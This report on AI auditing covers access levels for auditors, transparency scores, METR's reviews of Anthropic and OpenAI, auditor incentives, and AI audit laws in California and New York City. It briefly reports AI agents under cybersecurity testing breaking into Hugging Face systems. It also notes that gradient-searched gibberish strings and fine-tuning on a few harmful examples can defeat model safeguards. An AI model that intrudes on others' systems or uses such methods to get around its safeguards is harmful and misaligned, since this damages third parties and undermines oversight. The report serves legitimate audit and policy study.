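Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter queries and read the answers. Even this can reveal faults that reading documents would miss. The manual for the patient-record software might state that the software recognises allergies, while a query shows that it overlooks "comes out in a rash after penicillin". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works for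 any type of model.

Auditors who can only query a model can also be misled. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. These auditors also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it. If a filter catches all of the model's dangerous answers during the audit, the product looks safe, but the model can still give those answers to anyone who finds a way past the filter.

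With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the patient-record software always writes the most probable word, and for one record it gives the correct answer, "penicillin", 51 per cent and "none" 49 per cent. Repeated queries would return "penicillin" every time, but the auditor could see from the probabilities that a slight change to the record could produce a dangerous mistake.

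White-box access lets auditors inspect everything inside a model, including its weights and calculations, and train it further. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For an auditor who can only query the model, the simplest way to estimate the gradient for a million-pixel X-ray is to alter one pixel at a time, which takes about a million queries. With access to the weights, one pass backwards through the model's calculations gives the whole gradient. The auditor can then adjust all the pixels at once in the direction most likely to hide a tumour, and may find that the software misses it after a change no radiologist would notice. Similar searches on language models find strings of apparent gibberish that defeat the safeguards and that a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

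Further training can reveal abilities that safety training has only suppressed. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, an auditor limited to queries can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. If an auditor trains the model this way and it then gives working instructions, the auditor has found a dangerous ability that queries alone could have missed.

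Access to a model's internals can sometimes support a reassuring conclusion too. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model tailors its answers to users' politics. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect examples of answers that weren't tailored. White-box access would also let the auditor train a simple classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal states. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike. It is not proof, because the classifier may have missed a subtle signal, and they acknowledge that methods for interpreting internal states are imperfect.

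Casper and colleagues introduce the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about a model, including its training data, code, documentation and internal test results, and to help from the developer's staff. An auditor can have this access without seeing inside the model, and the other way round. It makes some faults much easier to find. For example, software that reads X-rays may score well on a test only because the test images were also in its training data and it memorised them. An auditor could discover this by comparing the two sets of files, but would struggle to see it in the model's weights. A conversation with an engineer might reveal that everyone who labelled the X-rays worked at the same hospital. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

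The practical benefit of deeper access remains uncertain, because Casper and colleagues reviewed existing techniques rather than comparing how many faults different teams found in the same system with different levels of access. Auditors with only black-box access can also partly compensate for its limits. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who searched for weaknesses in an open-weight model and then tried the same text on the closed models. But finding no faults is weaker evidence when the auditor had less access, and Casper and colleagues sensibly want audits to disclose what access the auditors had.

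### Access without leaks

Developers worry that deeper access will let their models or methods leak. One technical solution lets auditors run white-box tests remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In another, auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs the tests on the real model and data.

Remote access still needs limits, because an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from the results. In a neural network, each weight multiplies a signal. If a test shows a signal of 2 and a product of 0.6, the weight must be 0.3. With enough such results, an auditor could copy the model. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse some requests, but could also use it as an excuse. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes.

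Auditors can also work at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long inspected nuclear facilities on site, and employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, and they work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

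Contracts and laws can discourage auditors from revealing what they learn. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses, and American law limits their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think similar rules could reduce the risk of leaks from AI auditors to roughly the level that developers already accept from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. A developer can publish a hash of its model, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if even one weight changes. An auditor who recalculates the hash for the software running in a hospital can confirm that it is the version that passed the test. This would expose the kind of substitution that PIP made when it filled implants with a cheaper gel. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can also prove that the model with a given hash scores 95 per cent on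 a given test, without revealing the weights. Such a proof takes far more computation than the test itself, which makes it expensive for large models. It also proves only that the score is correct, and would be just as valid if the test images were too easy.

Researchers whom the developer has not invited usually test products as ordinary customers, and terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, even though a serious test requires them. A researcher who finds a flaw could lose the account needed to confirm it, or face a lawsuit. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a flaw privately and allowing time to fix it before publishing. The promise would also need to cover account suspensions. These protections would make black-box testing safer for outsiders but would not give them deeper access.

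### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies tell the public about their foundation models (general-purpose AI models). For the third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what a company must disclose to earn the point, and an example of a good disclosure. Some indicators require a company to name its five main sources for each kind of training data. Others cover computing power, the model's risks, or how people use it after release.

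The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven of the 13 companies in the Index submitted reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information themselves and used an AI agent to look for documents they might have missed.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
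| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The mean score was 40.69 (given as 40 in the researchers' summary), compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). OpenAI lost 14 points, and Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost two to six each, while IBM and Writer improved.

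The means for 2024 and 2025 are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. The mix of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 mean would have been about 49.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. Anthropic and Mistral prepared reports in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. A company that discloses something only when asked will lose points if it stops answering, even if it has removed nothing from its website.

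But some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and how the models affect society. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact, such as energy and water use. Six, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture.

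The most serious gap for reliability is in what companies disclose about tests. They publish many results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A hospital comparing two models' published scores on medical questions therefore can't tell whether the higher-scoring model is better at medicine or was trained on more of the questions.

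The Index also shows that a company can release its weights and still disclose little else. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but largely because of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged only 30. IBM was the only company that gave outside bodies such as auditors access to its training data.

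Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest. They averaged about five times as many points on the resources used to build a model. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy, but the reason can't be established from the scores alone.

A high score does not mean that a model is reliable, since a company can earn a point by disclosing a bad result. But publishing results does let outsiders question them. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque subjects, and suggest that governments consider intervening. California and the EU already require some disclosure about the risks of frontier AI, and Illinois law also includes publication requirements.

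### The argument over secrecy

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. A full account of how testers got a model to explain a nerve agent would be dangerous to publish. The public has less reason to want a training method that makes models cheaper kept secret, because it is mainly valuable to competitors, although a rival that used it to move faster might also take more risks.

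Weights are a special case because a company cannot recall them once they are published or stolen. Anyone who has them can then use further training to remove the safeguards.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share safety methods privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. Publication also lets independent scientists take part in setting safety standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they would gain much less from faster development than company employees would.

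Cotra's third argument is that readers can't tell careful evaluators from those who were too friendly to the company if evaluators publish only a verdict. Publishing their evidence and methods also lets other scientists find their mistakes. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

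Defenders of secrecy reply that auditors can see material that the public cannot. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access so that they can share evidence and reasoned conclusions, and that it wants them to understand its systems as well as it does.

However, every auditor that holds confidential information is another target for attackers. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

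### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a good test of this reply, because METR had unusually deep access and the public saw little of the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

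Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself. In Casper and colleagues' terms, METR had extensive outside-the-box access but not even black-box access to those models. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records for their test scores.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate doubled and the contributions add up, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

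In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned how close to 2 Anthropic's own estimate was only because an outsider had access to both versions.

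The public can check only part of METR's main conclusion. METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. These figures suggest an acceleration, but its size is very uncertain.

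METR also relied on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

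Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A government deciding whether to slow AI development would want to see that analysis, since a shortage of computing power, for example, might slow progress without any new law.

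Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. That could well be true, and someone worried about the speed of AI development might welcome the redactions. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from them, and readers can't judge whether a given passage was dangerous to publish or only valuable to a competitor.

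Confidential access works best for questions of fact. If an auditor reports that a company ran a test, or that the private version of a report differs from the public one, readers mainly need to trust the auditor's honesty. METR's main conclusion required much more interpretation. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and its own team was not unanimous. Other experts might have read it differently, so Cotra's case for publishing the evidence is especially strong here.

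Letting more independent people see the evidence would help even if Anthropic never published it. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for an earlier METR review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A second evaluator could likewise compare the two versions of METR's assessment and say publicly whether it agreed with the conclusions. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. Lawmakers could then ask their own experts to examine the redacted evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

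## Who pays, appoints and checks the auditors

The public cannot see the confidential evidence an auditor reviews, so it has to trust the auditor. Yet the company being audited usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Certifiers, financial auditors and credit-rating agencies commonly work this way, and most proposals for AI audits would also let the company choose its auditor.

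### How a client can influence its auditor

A company can get a favourable audit without anyone lying, by choosing its auditor carefully. Suppose its software for summarising patient records is a borderline case, and each of five audit firms has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing it. If the company picks one firm at random, the software has a 70 per cent chance of failing. If the company can learn each firm's likely verdict before hiring one, the chance of finding at least one that would pass the software is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. A hospital would see only the report from the firm the company hired.

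Once appointed, an auditor that hopes for repeat work is under pressure to please the client. An auditor that charges $500,000 a year and hopes to keep a client for four more years has $2 million at stake when it writes its first report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

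Clients can also limit what an auditor examines or publishes. If the software company lets its auditor test only typed records, even an honest auditor will miss faults in handwritten ones. If the company also controls publication, it can commission three audits and release only the most favorable.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions on three visits and report to the regulator. The scheme already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements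 at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
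- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

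The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, to see how honest auditors normally were. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the back-checks were above it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of readings as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but only 19 per cent of the back-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

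That figure was 23 percentage points lower under the new system, a drop of about 80 per cent. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than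 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay, because when it was introduced, reported pollution rose sharply at plants under the new system but not at the others. The researchers expected the parts to work best together. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a plant could look for a lenient one. With higher pay but no back-checks, a plant could still bribe its auditor with little risk.

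### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. But Gujarat limited repeat work and could strike off dishonest auditors, yet false reports were still routine while plants chose and paid their auditors. There is little reason to expect AI auditors to resist the same incentives better.

The Gujarat system would be easiest to copy for AI products with measurable faults and many competing makers. A second team could retest the same version of patient-record software, for example, and count the missing allergies. If the team back-checked one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsified ten would have an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check.

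Audits of frontier developers would be harder to check this way. An auditor who had two such clients and falsified both audits would escape the same checks 64 per cent of the time. Back-checks also depend on measurements that two teams can make in the same way. The pace of research at Anthropic is largely a matter of judgement, so a second team's disagreement with METR about it would not have shown that METR was careless or dishonest.

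Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it needed. The auditors' findings also went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. If nobody acts on an honest AI audit, a developer has much less reason to fix what it reveals.

### Proposed remedies

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the cheapest and easiest remedy to adopt. A hospital that learns a software company paid the auditor of its product has reason to doubt the findings, but can't tell whether the payment changed them. Disclosure is more useful when the hospital can choose another product with a more independent audit.

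A cooling-off period prevents auditors from taking a job with a company they have just audited, or from auditing a recent employer. This removes the temptation to be lenient in return for a job, but auditors may still be lenient to win another contract. Compulsory rotation limits repeat contracts by making the company change auditors every few years. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported rotation for financial audits, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Gujarat's experience with a three-year limit suggests that rotation does little on its own, since an auditor who loses one client can still attract others by being lenient.

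Auditors paid from pooled or public funds don't depend on a particular client for their fee. Anthropic proposed this kind of funding in June 2026, along with a possible licensing system, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But under Anthropic's proposal, developers would still hire their own evaluators. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would license auditors but have each large developer hire one. Under either plan, a lenient auditor could still win more work, even if the money came from a common fund.

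If a regulator assigned auditors, developers could not shop around for one. But they would have to show their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen, so they would need strong assurances about its security. The regulator would also have to know enough about AI to match auditors with developers.

Auditors could also be made liable for careless work. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups argued that AI auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. But establishing liability can be slow. In the PIP case, the certifier was found negligent a decade after the fraud was discovered. A court can judge negligence more easily when the profession has agreed what a careful audit involves, and AI auditors have not agreed on this. Until they do, liability might lead them to hedge every conclusion or turn away the riskiest clients.

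### California's two laws

California adopted some of these remedies in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. The first, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish its criteria and application requirements by 1 January 2028 but sets no date for the first designation.

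An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. A designated auditor may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but may not let its payment depend on the result. A company can still hire a different auditor the next year, and the law doesn't require companies to rotate auditors or the agency to assign them.

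SB 813 doesn't require companies to have their AI systems audited. But if someone sues a company over harm from its AI system, the court must treat an audit to a standard identified under the law as relevant, though not conclusive. Suppose a patient has a severe reaction because an AI summary of her medical records left out her allergy. The software company could show the court a favourable audit, and she could reply that the auditor had tested the software only on typed records. This rule gives companies a reason to pay for an audit, but also to prefer a lenient auditor.

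Designated auditors must report each year on their methods and on changes in their governance and funding that affect their independence, but they need not report how many of their clients passed. The agency could use pass rates to decide which auditors to examine more closely, although a high rate might reflect unusually good clients rather than leniency. The law lists grounds the agency must consider for suspending an auditor, including false statements, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses, but it does not provide for random repeat audits.

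The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before they sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must give each client a signed report, and they may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. They also may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version had a 12-month cooling-off period for moves between auditor and client in either direction, but the digest of the final law does not mention it.

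Members of the public can report misconduct through the registry. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors' employees who expose wrongdoing also have protection, which matters because a client is unlikely to complain about a report that is too favourable. In Gujarat, plants and their auditors both benefited from false readings, and only back-checks revealed how common these were.

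A bill in Ohio, a pilot programme in Connecticut and Virginia's HB 797 also concern independent verification of AI. TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, warned that companies operating in several states could face conflicting rules. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable, which should reduce duplication if other states do the same.

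### METR's dependence on AI companies

An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on its cooperation. METR is funded almost entirely by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into systems at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. OpenAI paid no fee, but the investigators used an estimated $400,000 in free credits for its models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A whole AAL-1 audit might cost that much. They needed the credits because they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, most too long for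 people to read in full.

METR could probably have paid for the computing itself. It reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. But OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit for its models tenfold and gave them a version without the filters that had obstructed their work on cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading and was also one of the models under investigation. METR warned that the AI models it used for analysis were often unreliable and had probably influenced its impressions. A competitor's model would have avoided using a model to help investigate itself, though OpenAI might have refused to let the transcripts leave its control.

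OpenAI also had considerable influence over the investigation and the report. It set the period to be examined and agreed seven questions with METR, including one that OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR also made changes to emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments.

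METR explained openly that it relies on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns had affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation to let the researchers in. OpenAI also invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data, and the second return visit gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. Cooperation therefore improved the evidence, though it also limited what METR could publish.

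METR faced similar pressures earlier that year in a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the public report, but each could withdraw without explanation before approving the release of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't know whether another company took part and then left. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also says METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

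METR takes no fees, but it needs access, which a company can refuse next time if it dislikes a report. A central fund like Gujarat's would not solve this problem, but a legal right to access would make criticism less risky. Anthropic's June proposal would give evaluators a developer's unredacted risk report, its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could generally publish their criticisms.

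Apollo Research, another AI evaluator, normally charges the companies it works for. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators need fair pay for their field to become an established industry. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in them. It still has a commercial reason to keep its clients happy. METR avoids that, but donors may not be willing to fund enough evaluators for every company that needs one.

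### The shortage of auditors

People qualified to audit frontier AI are hard to count because no agreed qualification exists. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the field "virtually non-existent" in their letter opposing AB 1405. They had an interest in saying so, and certifiers and product testers already do related work. But even METR, one of the best-known evaluators, said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

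METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff. It has already placed six people at Anthropic, and placing six at each of the four companies in its joint assessment would take 24, leaving almost nobody for other developers or for research into better tests. AI can do some of the reading, but the Hugging Face investigation showed that people still need time to check its work.

Gujarat could draw its auditors from established professions. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience. AI auditors have no similarly established training. Much of the relevant experience can be gained only at AI companies, so some of the best candidates will have former colleagues at the companies they would audit, or own shares in them. A long cooling-off period would protect their independence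 but keep them from auditing while their knowledge was most current.

Accounting firms could help ease the shortage of AI auditors. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules under certain conditions, since a state board already regulates them. Accountants know how to examine records and document their findings, but they would need AI specialists to judge whether a model was tested well. SB 813 calls for staff with "sufficient technical expertise" but doesn't fund their training. Anthropic's proposal would have the government support new evaluators.

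Few people will train as AI auditors while audits are voluntary, yet businesses cite the shortage of auditors as a reason not to make audits compulsory. Illinois's new audit requirement should create some demand. If demand grows faster than the supply of auditors, good auditors will be able to turn down clients who try to influence them, but bad ones will be harder to remove. An AI regulator might hesitate to ban one of the few firms able to do the work, whereas Gujarat's regulator could have struck off an audit firm and still had dozens left.

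## What laws requiring AI audits have produced

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to hire an auditor every year to check certain hiring software for bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial systems.

### New York City's bias audits

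The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that score job applicants, when they replace human judgement or substantially assist it. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these rules, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

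The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members the tool selects, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 27 of 90 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination but does not prove it. With so few applicants, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time if the tool treated men and women alike. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio of 0.75 but sets no minimum ratio. The employer can therefore keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

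Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone, so the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues warn in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that these figures may not reflect how employers use a tool, because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

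The audits cover race and sex but not age or disability. They also don't test whether a tool picks people who can do the job. A program that scored applicants at random would usually have good impact ratios if enough people applied.

### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit report.

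The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gave the software's scores more weight than any other factor would need an audit.

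An employer without a report might therefore use no such software, have decided that the law does not apply, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether the missing report breaks the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

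Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant build a case, and losing that case could cost the employer far more than the city's penalties. Wright and colleagues put those penalties at no more than $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest the published audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is.

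The law has had some effect even though it sets no pass mark. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. Its applicants no longer face a biased program, but nobody has to audit the recruiters who make the decisions instead.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the low count in the earlier study, because each audit reports many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53 per cent.

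In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the selection rates. If *a* women are known to have applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and the sex of another *x* applicants is unknown, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from *s*/(*a* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

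Suppose another 30 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all 30 were women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 27/120, or 0.225, and the ratio would drop from 0.75 to 0.56. If all 30 were women whom the tool selected, the rate would be 57/120 and the ratio would rise to 1.19. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

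Some audits contained little or no information about the employer's own hiring. The law lets employers pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, or use "test data" if there are too few real records. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how a tool treats real people. The reports JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some underlying results, though Gerchick and colleagues could not establish why.

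One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool failed in any respect.

Comparing audits over time is also difficult. The city has no public collection of reports, and some employers or auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. The researchers recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a requirement to keep old audits available.

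### The Comptroller's review

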